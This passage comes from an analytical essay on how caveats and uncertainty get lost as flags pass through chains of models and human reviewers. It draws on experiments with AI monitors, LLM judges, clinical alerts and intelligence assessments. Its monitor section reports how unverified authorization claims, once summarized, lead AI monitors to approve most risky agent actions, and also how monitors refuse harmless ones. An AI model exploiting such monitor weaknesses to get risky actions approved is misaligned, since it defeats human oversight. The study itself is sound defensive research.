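Some of these changes are harmless, since a present-tense sentence can be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were true. They finished testing in March 2025, so rates for current models may differ. The change from a finding to a recommendation matters most for safety systems, because a summarizer could similarly turn "this message resembles requests for poisons" into "block this message."

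### What the monitor decides at the end

Hu then connected the parts in a chain. An agent proposed an action with a marked claim, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarized the proposal, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary into a memory note, and a monitor made a decision. The table compares decisions on the original note with decisions at the end of the chain.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, original note | Risky actions approved, after the chain | Harmless actions refused, original note | Harmless actions refused, after the chain |
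|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

With the original note, Qwen2.5-14B approved no actions, not even the harmless ones. After the note passed through the chain, it approved every harmless action and more than half of the risky ones. All three monitors went from refusing too much to approving too much.

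The chain test had no version without a claim, which makes these increases harder to interpret. In the earlier test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 75% of the same risky actions when the note didn't mention authorization, more than the 57% it approved after the chain. For this monitor, the chain may only have removed the extra caution the marker caused. The other two monitors ended far above their no-claim rates of 24% and 30%, so something in the rewritten notes probably made them more permissive. The notes differed in length and form between the two tests, so the comparison is rough.

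The removal of the status from notes explains only part of the result. The chain removed it from 15 of the 40 risky notes, and Llama-3.1-8B approved 85% of those. Its overall approval rate was 81%, so it must have approved about 79% of the 25 notes that still contained some wording about verification. The same calculation gives 63% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50% for Qwen2.5-14B.

Hu's test of a better summarizer confirmed that a caveat can remain in a summary and still lose its effect. Replacing Qwen2.5-1.5B with Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of notes that kept the status wording from 59% to 98%. Approval of risky actions fell by only ten points for each of two monitors, from 58% to 48% and from 53% to 43%, and with so few items even that drop could be chance. The new summaries tended to state the authorization first and add something like "Verification not available" at the end. A reader might take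 that to mean that a record was missing, not that the permission was in doubt.

Restoring the marker as a tag at the end of the 15 notes that had lost it reduced approval by 15 to 27 percentage points, but approval remained between 41% and 69%. However, 11 of these notes had also lost the authorization claim and become plain instructions, so their approval does not clearly show the effect of a claim remaining after its caveat was lost. The monitor may have approved them as ordinary instructions that gave it no reason to refuse.

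### Telling monitors to distrust unverified claims

Hu tested an obvious remedy by telling six open monitors to count authorization only if someone had verified it, and to refuse or escalate everything else. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B both stopped responding to the loss of the marker. The instruction worked well for the 14B model, which still approved 99% of harmless actions with verified permission, but the 7B model approved only 70% of them.

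The other monitors did worse. Llama-3.1-8B approved only 2% of harmless actions labeled "VERIFIED", so it had not applied the distinction in the instruction. The effect of losing the marker grew for Qwen2.5-1.5B. An operator would have to test such an instruction on each monitor, using both harmless and risky cases. Hu recommends passing the status as a separate, structured field attached to the claim.

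### How model judges react to hedges

A language model may also judge an answer to be worse because it expresses doubt. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, took 2,000 answers to factual questions and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that", without changing the facts. Five models then marked each answer right or wrong after being given a reference answer.

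GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers without added phrases and 73.7% with hedges. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Both judges also rejected more wrong answers that contained hedges, so hedging made them stricter overall, much as the "unverified" marker made Hu's monitors refuse both risky and harmless actions. Phrases that expressed confidence had a smaller, usually slightly negative effect.

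Some judges showed little or no penalty. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained hedges, and Llama-3-70B's acceptance fell by only three points. Hedges barely affected human judges, whose accuracy on 100 answers in each version was 87.3% without added phrases and 87.0% with hedges.

Llama-3-70B was much less steady when it had to choose between two answers. It preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, that share fell to 22.8%. Developers often use comparisons like this to evaluate and train models, so a biased judge could reward a model for leaving out honest doubts.

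In a safety chain, the effect would depend on which statement was hedged. In the nurse's case, a later model that penalised hedges might give the queue entry "Poisoning, high" more weight than the guard model's better-informed "probably clinical". This is a prediction, since Lee and colleagues tested factual answers.

### How rank adds authority

A claim can also gain authority from the person it is attributed to. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, stating that a certain person thought a certain answer was correct. The person had one of four ranks, which in medicine ranged from first-year medical student to board-certified physician. They tested each of eleven models with endorsements of both right and wrong answers from every rank.

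A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. An endorsement of a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when it came from a first-year student and by 35.6 points when it came from a physician. The physician's endorsement of a wrong answer also increased the model's confidence in its answers. A physician's endorsement of the correct answer raised accuracy by 38.1 points.

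Physicians are right more often than students, so giving them more weight is reasonable. But the models relied on a title they could not check and an opinion given without reasons, which is dangerous. In a safety chain, a label such as "confirmed by senior reviewer" could have the same effect, even if the reviewer had not read the conversation.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18 points higher on medical questions with a wrong hint from a first-year student than with no hint, so adding the hint must have changed something besides trust. The gain shrank as the endorser's rank rose, and became a 6-point loss when the hint came from a physician. Mammen and colleagues also report that reasoning models were about as easily misled as other models. But they read each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, which probably gave the reasoning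 models no chance to reason. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters.

An expert-sounding style may influence a model much as a title does. The researchers compared a model's internal activations for expert-sounding and casual answers, all correct and none with a title attached. Subtracting the difference from the model's activations made it less likely to be misled by physicians' wrong endorsements, while adding it made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. A fluent, professional assessment from a guard model might therefore carry more weight than its accuracy justifies.

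### Confidence laundering

Shi and colleagues use the term confidence laundering for a failure that can occur even when no sentence is false or missing. An agent makes an uncertain choice, the interface turns it into a clean result such as a search query or a completed form, and the next component relies on it too much. Unlike semantic laundering, which concerns the support for a claim, confidence laundering concerns the agent's uncertainty when it made the choice. The next component cannot recover that uncertainty by making a new confidence estimate, because a near-tie between options and a confident choice can produce the same output.

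To measure what different handoffs preserve, Shi and colleagues had the small model Qwen-1.5B answer questions with the help of web search. They sampled 20 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If a share p_i of the answers falls into group i, the uncertainty is the semantic entropy

H = −Σ p_i × log p_i

which is zero when all 20 answers agree and grows as they spread over more groups. A separate predictor then had to tell which answers came from questions with high uncertainty. It received the answer alone or with one of three additions:

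| Passed on with the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| An uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| A description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The model's internal activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen certain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A description in words was more useful than a score, perhaps because it could mention weak or conflicting evidence. For the nurse's request, "probably clinical, occupation unconfirmed" identifies what the next stage should check, which a score of 0.58 can't do.

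The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. By one of the study's definitions, about 79% of the questions had high uncertainty. If the predictor's test used the same definition and mix of questions, always answering "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the description in words. The AUROC values don't have this problem.

The experiment also tested only whether a predictor could detect uncertainty, not whether an agent would act better with that information. It treated uncertainty as high when the model's answers varied, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain. Shi and colleagues report that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tried in another comparison, but they don't explain how they measured overconfidence. Passing on internal activations also requires access to the model and a receiver that can use them,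 which rules it out for many systems built from different companies' products.

### Planted errors in a financial report

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed known errors through a longer chain. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst agent computed changes and ratios, a writer agent turned them into prose, and a reviewer agent checked the report for internal consistency. Each agent received only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer could not consult the filings.

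Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output for 140 questions. They changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their illustration, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst derives a growth rate from it, the writer attributes the growth to supply problems, and the reviewer approves the result as sound analysis.

GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the filings, detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% after the analyst, 53.2% after the writer and 50.9% after the reviewer. A program that compared numbers with reference values found 91.9% at the start and 67.1% at the end. Both missed the same 82 errors (23.7%) in the final report.

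Singh and Pawar conclude that each rewrite makes the errors harder to detect, but some errors had probably dropped out of the text. In a similar chain with another model and no checks, only 65.9% of the planted errors remained after the writer's step. If all 82 undetected errors had dropped out of the final report, GPT-4o would have caught about 67% of those that remained, not much less than the initial 72.0%. The true decline lies between this small drop and the one Singh and Pawar report.

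Stronger judges helped at the first stage, where the best one tested, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87.0% of the errors. Wrong percentages were easier to find than wrong dollar amounts. A judge without the source can only assess whether a claim is plausible, and a changed dollar amount often remained plausible for a large company.

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a system verifies matters more than whether it verifies. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report. With one check at the end, 58.4% survived, and with a check at each of the three handoffs, only 16.2% did.

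The experiment does not isolate the effect of timing, because the checks at the handoffs sent corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only report errors. The final check could therefore hardly have reduced error survival, however accurate it was. A fair comparison would let it send the report back for revision. Such a check might have removed many of the errors, because the number-matching program still found two thirds of them at the end of the first chain.

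All these checks also had reference values to compare with, and they raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions. A safety system rarely has such values, since no table lists what each user intends. The closest substitute is to check the full conversation, which would correspond to giving the reviewer agent the filings.

Of the 346 errors, the check after the researcher detected 75.4%, the one after the analyst 51.7% and the one after the writer 10.7%. The earlier checks had left only 24.6% of the errors in the writer's text, so the last check caught about 43% of the remaining errors. Singh and Pawar infer that nearly 90% of errors escape once they are part of a narrative, but that figure includes errors the earlier checks had already removed. The last check's rate is still well below the first's, which supports checking early, though less strongly than the published figures suggest.

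Corrections also had drawbacks. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent removed the wrong figure without using the right one. The reports' average score for internal consistency was 3.93 out of 5 with checks at the handoffs, compared with 4.44 with only a final check, but this score doesn't measure factual accuracy. With checks at the handoffs, 96 of the 140 reports contained none of the planted errors, compared with 28 with only a final check.

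Outside evidence also helped when agents discussed a question together. In Jamshidi (2026), *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, six agents read one another's answers over five rounds. A defence that combined external checking, adjustable trust and the isolation of unreliable agents cut the rate of unsupported claims from 11.8% to 7.2%.

### The missing test of a provisional harm flag

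These experiments concern permissions, facts and exam answers. None of them passes a provisional harm flag along a chain and measures how often a later model blocks a harmless request. Hu's test with harmful prompts comes closest, but its unverified claim was that the request was allowed.

The results for permissions may not carry over to flags. If a monitor treats "unverified" as information about the strength of a claim, adding the word to "possible poisoning" should lead to fewer blocks. But if the word simply makes the monitor cautious, as it seems to have done with Hu's harmless actions, it could lead to more blocks, even though the caveat was meant to protect the nurse.

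Lek and colleagues found that an unsafe prompt made some of the guards they tested judge a harmless response more harshly, so an alarming flag might also sway a verdict. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they rarely changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing tendencies. Such a judge might ignore a weak flag on a request it considered harmless, or ignore the sentence about the nurse's patient if the word "toxic" had already led it to a verdict.

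Hu's design could be adapted to test how a flag's wording affects a monitor's decision to block a conversation. Monitors would judge the same harmful and harmless conversations under four conditions: no flag, "possible poisoning, unverified", "poisoning", and "poisoning, confirmed". Some monitors would receive the full conversation and others only a summary. Comparing the results with and without a flag would show how many blocks the flag caused, and the harmless conversations would show how many of those blocks were mistakes.

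## Studies of people who receive automated alerts

Many safety systems leave the final decision to a person, who should catch the detectors' mistakes. Hospitals and computer security teams work similarly, and researchers have studied how their staff respond to medication warnings, sepsis scores and network alarms. The numbers from these studies don't transfer directly to a queue of flagged conversations, but the same two kinds of failure probably occur there.

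People develop alert fatigue when they receive too many poor alerts, and they start to dismiss even the correct ones. Automation bias leads people to accept an automated result even when information within their reach contradicts it. A reviewer who hasn't read the conversation might close the nurse's entry, "Poisoning, high", because of alert fatigue or confirm it because of automation bias, and in both cases the record will show that a person reviewed it.

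### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish two ways of trusting an alarm: compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should lower only compliance, and misses should lower only reliance. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner has reason to doubt its warnings but still has no reason to suspect a fire when it is silent.

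Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how 32 students worked with different alarms. Each student kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

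| | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a correct alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreed with a correct alarm | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with a correct silence | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with a wrong silence | – | – | 5% |

As expected, students whose alarm missed failures checked the gauge themselves and caught nearly all of those failures, and they still responded at once when the alarm sounded.

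False alarms did more damage. Students took four times as long to respond to a correct alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first, but still accepted about a third of the false ones. Their reliance on the alarm's silence also fell. This group's alarm never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But they steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. They were also worse at telling failures from normal trials than students who had no alarm. Each group had only about eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

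*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found the same asymmetry with alarms that made both kinds of mistake. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". Changing the green cue's accuracy from 75% to 95% did not affect how much students followed the red one. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, students gave the green cue no measurable weight, even though it was right 90% of the time. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), a later journal article on this work, reports that the asymmetry also appeared in response times but not in the students' own estimates.

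It is unclear why false alarms make people trust an alert system's silence less. People may notice false alarms more than misses, but Wiczorek and colleagues gave feedback after every trial and made both kinds of error equally visible. Or people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of unreliability makes them check for themselves.

The alarms in these experiments were correct far more often than flags in a safety queue are. Even in the group with the least accurate alarms, more than half were correct, compared with one flag in 560 in the invented classifier example. If the same mechanism operates when so few flags are correct, too many false flags would make reviewers distrust the system's decisions to allow requests as well as its decisions to flag them.

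### Medication alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses. Doctors can usually override a warning, often by choosing a reason from a list. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%.

A high override rate does not prove that doctors ignore alerts. In studies where experts checked overrides against patients' charts and clinical guidelines, they judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor who plans extra monitoring has used the alert, even though the software records an override.

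The results also depended on the type of alert. Experts judged at least 63% of allergy alert overrides appropriate in every study that checked them, but the share for drug interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95%. All five studies that examined harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

People are right to dismiss many alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), reviewers judged only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher across all drugs.

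The term "alert fatigue" covers two explanations, which Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which people have too much to sort through and too little time to find what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect because people have seen it before. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

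The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, so workload mattered less than the number and quality of the alerts.

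The study found little sign of desensitisation. Responses to only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then fell, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the question. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

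Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, while those who had first accepted it overrode 58.4%. Overriding repeats may be sensible, because a repeated alert often contains no new information. Reviewers of a safety queue may likewise learn to dismiss alerts when a single sentence keeps triggering flags.

Ancker and colleagues ran an observational study, so part of the effect may come from differences between the clinicians' patients. Because nobody checked which overrides were mistakes, the study shows how often clinicians acted on alerts but not how much harm came from dismissing them.

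Staff can also stop relying on alerts without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a participant described the existing alerts as ineffective and added, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". In a survey that asked only about fatigue, this answer would count as a good result.

### Sepsis scores

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a company whose software manages patient records, sells a model that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert.

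The first version of Epic's sepsis model became well known in 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team explains that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

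Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and it is better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined about 227,000 patient visits at four US health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

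The thresholds were 14, 29, 35 and 37 on a scale of 0 to 100. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert at only one of the health systems, although the model had the same name at all of them. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, and the health systems differed in how common sepsis was and how early it began.

The results look worse if every score above the threshold counts as a separate alert, as it might for a nurse who receives them all. Staff would then have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing alerts for eight hours after the first reduces their number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

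*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a similar gap for the second version. The model's ranking score (AUROC) was 0.86 when the researchers evaluated it once per patient, but 0.62 when they evaluated every prediction. The share of correct flags fell from 14.5% to 4%. Per-patient evaluation often uses only the highest score from a patient's stay, so it ignores how many alerts staff received. Safety evaluations that score each account or conversation only once could hide a reviewer's workload in the same way.

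Sepsis alerts can be useful even when false alarms are frequent. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 19,580 emergency patients, in which alert systems were associated with faster treatment and a 19% lower risk of death. The systems and hospitals varied, and better-run hospitals may have been more likely to install alerts. Still, a flag that is usually wrong can justify a quick bedside check, but not writing "sepsis" in the patient's record.

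### Security alarms

Security operations centres are teams that watch for attacks on large organisations' computer networks. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21. Participants said that most alarms do not reveal an attack, but the study recorded their impressions and did not count alarms.

Many of these alarms are what the participants called "benign triggers", in which a tool correctly detects the behaviour it was built to detect, but the behaviour is legitimate. For example, an administrator who scans the network for weaknesses looks much like an intruder who does the same. Analysts tell the two apart by knowing what is normal in their own organisation. The flag on the nurse's question is also a benign trigger, because the question really was about poisoning but was legitimate.

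Because analysts depend on this local knowledge, their decisions are hard for anyone else to check. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked them whether each alarm indicated a genuine problem, and why. According to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, 83% of the decisions were correct, but the analysts hardly ever justified them correctly.

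People can be good at a task without being able to explain how they do it, so the analysts' decisions can still be informative without reasons. If the analysts were equally accurate on true and false alarms, their confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.17, or about 5, which is useful evidence but far from proof. But a later stage that receives only the verdict could not recover the reasons even by asking the analyst, which makes this an extreme case of uncertainty absorption.

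### When child-welfare workers saw a wrong score

Studies of alert fatigue rarely show what happens when a person sees a specific wrong score. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study this. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which cases to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The software labels a case a "mandatory screen-in" if the predicted risk is above a certain level, and a worker then needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

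For some time the software calculated certain inputs wrongly, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, so the tool mainly changed which families received a visit.

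Workers also corrected many of the tool's mistakes. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correctly labeled cases must have been higher, and the gap between the two groups is more than nine percentage points.

Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Visits to the families supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

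Workers had more difficulty correcting scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated these cases about as often as cases with accurate scores. This may be because a call can reveal a danger the score missed but can rarely prove that a child is safe. The nurse has the same disadvantage, because her conversation can show that an innocent purpose is likely but can't prove it.

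A mistaken mandatory label still had considerable authority. Workers followed it in more than half of the cases, perhaps partly because they needed approval to do otherwise. Some of the resulting investigations may have been justified for other reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the displayed score only with the model's own corrected output, which is also an estimate of risk.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call and could open the records behind the score, so they did not depend on the software's faulty version of those records. They had also made these decisions without a score before, so colleagues trained after the tool arrived might do worse. The reviewer who has forty seconds and sees only "Poisoning, high" has none of the information that let the Allegheny County workers correct errors.

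### Experiments with wrong AI advice

In other experiments, people resisted wrong advice much less. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

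| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of the radiologists could see the mammogram, so access to the evidence did not protect them as it seems to have protected the child-welfare workers. However, the table exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. We would need the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the same images to tell how much of the difference came from correct suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones doing harm.

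Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

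Professional training may help more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that more advanced training had a strong protective effect, although the sample was too small to measure the effect precisely.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared notes written in ordinary practice by doctors whose patients had first used a chatbot with notes by doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They took this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. But a comparison of whole sets of notes could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor followed bad advice, and the trial did not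 insert errors to test how doctors would respond.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the mixed results. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a correct answer that a person could in principle find. When a tool predicts what people will do, researchers more often find algorithm aversion, in which users who have seen a tool make mistakes ignore it even if it is more accurate than they are. Safety review involves both kinds of judgement, since a reviewer may have to determine whether a message asks about a poison and predict whether the sender will use it. A reviewer might therefore accept the detector's category too readily and distrust its estimate of risk.

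### From overload to authority

These findings suggest two ways in which weak flags could gain authority when there are too many of them. An organisation that can't review them all might let software act on them, or it might keep the reviewers but give them so little time that they approve flags without properly checking them. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence | Measured or inferred |
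|---|---|---|
| False alarms make people respond more slowly | Student experiment by Dixon and colleagues | Measured in a laboratory |
| People accept fewer alerts when they receive more of them, especially repeats | Clinical records studied by Ancker and colleagues | Measured as an association |
| People accept wrong results that they had the means to question | Mammogram experiment, trial with 44 physicians, De-Arteaga and colleagues | Measured, mostly in simulations |
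| Overload leads an organisation to automate the response | No direct test in these studies | Inferred |
| Later stages treat a hurried review as confirmation | Language models' deference to titles | Inferred for people |

The first two steps lead to dismissal and the third to acceptance, so the table does not show which way an overloaded reviewer will err. The outcome may depend largely on which response takes less effort. In a hospital study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped a prescription in 96.9% of cases, warnings in 54.2% and reminders in 1.0%.

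The levels covered different kinds of problem, and alerts for the most dangerous problems were more likely to be mandatory, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the level itself. However, the researchers observed that prescriptions with an inappropriate indication were more likely to go through because the hospital had downgraded those alerts to reminders. If effort matters as much as this suggests, busy reviewers will mostly dismiss flags when dismissal takes one click and mostly confirm them when it requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval.

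A hurried confirmation adds very little evidence. Suppose a classifier and a guard model have raised the chance that a request is harmful to 14.6%, as in the earlier example, and a human then reviews it. Using invented error rates, say a careful reviewer confirms 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Her likelihood ratio is 18, so her confirmation raises the chance to about 75%. A hurried reviewer confirms 95% of harmful requests and 80% of harmless ones. His likelihood ratio is 1.2, so his confirmation raises the chance only to 17%. Both entries would read "confirmed by human reviewer", and a later stage that decides on a suspension could not distinguish them.

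Dismissing alerts unread also creates false confidence. If a reviewer closes entries from the same queue without looking at them, 14.6% of the closed entries are harmful. Each of these is then recorded as "reviewed, no violation" although nobody checked it, and that record may count in the user's favour when the next flag arrives.

None of these studies followed an organisation as it decided to automate its response to alerts. Allegheny County introduced its score because workers could not systematically use the hundreds of data items in each case, but it kept the workers in charge rather than letting the score trigger action alone. Some security centres have gone further and give junior analysts a fixed procedure for each type of alarm, which leaves them little to judge.

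Automation can be better than human review. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students would have made better decisions by following the cues blindly than by combining them with their own impressions. In Allegheny County, following the software blindly would have repeated every mistake its fault caused. The students saw a blurred image for only two seconds, while the child-welfare workers had the call and the original records. A reviewer who sees only a category and a priority is in a worse position than the students. Replacing her with software would lose almost no evidence, and the entry would no longer be recorded as confirmed by a person.

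## What intelligence inquiries found about lost caveats

Intelligence services pass information along a chain like the one that carries the nurse's request. A source talks to an officer, the officer writes a report, analysts combine reports into an assessment, and a minister may quote the assessment in a speech. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, official inquiries read the papers from each step of such a chain and interviewed the people who had written them. They could trace a doubt through a working organisation over several years, which was not possible in the experiments on language models.

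The central document is a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, in which the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no biological weapons, no substantial chemical stocks and no revived nuclear programme.

The longest accounts of the failure are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. Neither body found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Both studied a failure after its outcome was known, so their findings don't show how often agencies drop caveats from assessments that turn out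 to be right.

### Layering

The Senate committee used the word "layering" for building a new assessment mainly on earlier judgements, with little new reporting. It considered this legitimate and often useful, as long as the new assessment takes account of the uncertainty in all the judgements beneath it. In the Estimate, several important ones did not. The committee's clearest example concerns chemical weapons:

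1. Analysts judged that the presence of a specific tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. Largely because of this judgement, they assessed that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002.
3. Largely because of that assessment, they wrote in the Estimate that Iraq was producing chemical agents again and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons, much of it in the past year.

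Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three inferences has a 70% chance of being right if the one beneath it is right, and that nothing else supports the conclusion. The conclusion then has about a 34% chance of being right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). But an analyst who treats the inference beneath as fact will still report 70%.

The Estimate did contain caveats. It said there was little specific information on the chemical stockpile, but still expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical agents and gave a range for their weight. Other caveats made the threat look larger. The Estimate warned that intelligence agencies were probably seeing only part of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was good at hiding them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out that the Estimate did not add that the programmes might be dormant.

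Analysts also explained away missing evidence as concealment. When UN inspectors found no weapons work at a vaccine institute that the Estimate had listed as a suspected weapons site, analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA took years of fruitless searches as a sign that the mobile factories were well hidden.

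Under Bayes' rule, if finding a mobile factory would have made the programme more probable, a search that finds nothing must make it less probable. Skilful concealment can make the reduction very small, but cannot turn it into an increase. A safety system would break the same rule if it treated both a suspicious reply and an innocent one as signs of a jailbreak.

### Curveball

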